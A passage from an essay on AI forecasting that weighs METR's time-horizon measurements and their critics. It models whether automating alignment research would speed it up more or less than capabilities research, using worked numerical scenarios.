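*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's original version, the time horizon doubled about every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and finds that models are still improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most of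 these are software tasks. The results show how quickly AI is getting better at carrying out research, including alignment experiments, but not whether it can tell which experiments are informative.

METR also tried tasks closer to that question, and the models did worse. Newsroom America describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These two tasks may be more relevant here than the time horizon, because designing evaluations is one of the scarcest skills in alignment research and assessing philosophical arguments resembles the field's conceptual work.

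Models are improving at evaluation design too. According to the same account, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". It isn't clear how this fits with the finding that no evaluation was useful, unless the standard for usefulness was higher. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so forecasters have no doubling time for judgement to use in their forecasts.

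In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) doubts that the time horizon describes real research, even when answers can be checked. He compared extrapolations from METR's measure with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The sources probably differ in their tasks and standards for success, which could explain some of the gap.

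For the three-stage project, though, a large error of this kind would matter little. If thinking became ten times as fast instead of 100 times, the overall speedup would fall from 2.8 to 2.5. An error in estimating how quickly people or AI can judge results would change the speedup much more.

### Would capabilities research speed up as much?

Faster alignment research doesn't help much if dangerous capabilities arrive sooner by the same factor. Suppose that, at the old pace, alignment would take four more years and dangerous capabilities would arrive in five. If both speed up 2.8-fold, alignment takes 17 months and dangerous capabilities arrive in 21, so alignment's lead shrinks from a year to four months.

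Alignment and capabilities research share many limits. Both need GPUs, long training runs, and people or agents who can recognise a good idea. Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that evaluation problems can also slow the automation of capabilities research. But he adds that mistakes in other fields might do less harm, and that wider automation of science might come only after much of the time for alignment research has passed.

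Lermen expects automation to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research because capabilities are easier to score. In 2024 the strongest publicly reported model solved about 20% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and by early 2026 several models solved more than 85%. An agent trying to improve that score can measure whether it has succeeded. The note *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, written for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, also discusses whether people can automate alignment research as fast as capabilities research.

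If easier scoring lets a capabilities project spend only 5% of its time on judging, with 50% on thinking and 45% on experiments, the same gains in thinking and experiments as before would make it 3.6 times as fast. Dangerous capabilities would then arrive after 17 months instead of 21, and alignment research would lose its lead.

Capabilities research might instead speed up less than alignment research. If it spends 30% of its time on thinking, 65% on experiments and 5% on judging, it becomes only 2.6 times as fast, and alignment keeps a lead of almost six months. This split is plausible for work on pretraining, which often needs larger experiments than alignment research does. Work on known alignment failures, such as Chen and colleagues', can also be scored, much like the capabilities work that Lermen describes. Alignment research seems most likely to fall behind in the parts that are harder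 to score.

Some alignment work also has to happen in real time. Suppose one of the four years is spent watching how models behave in use and can't be shortened. If everything else in both fields speeds up 2.8-fold, alignment would take 25 months and capabilities 21. A company could slow its capabilities research until the observations are in, but its competitors might carry on. This is one reason Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.
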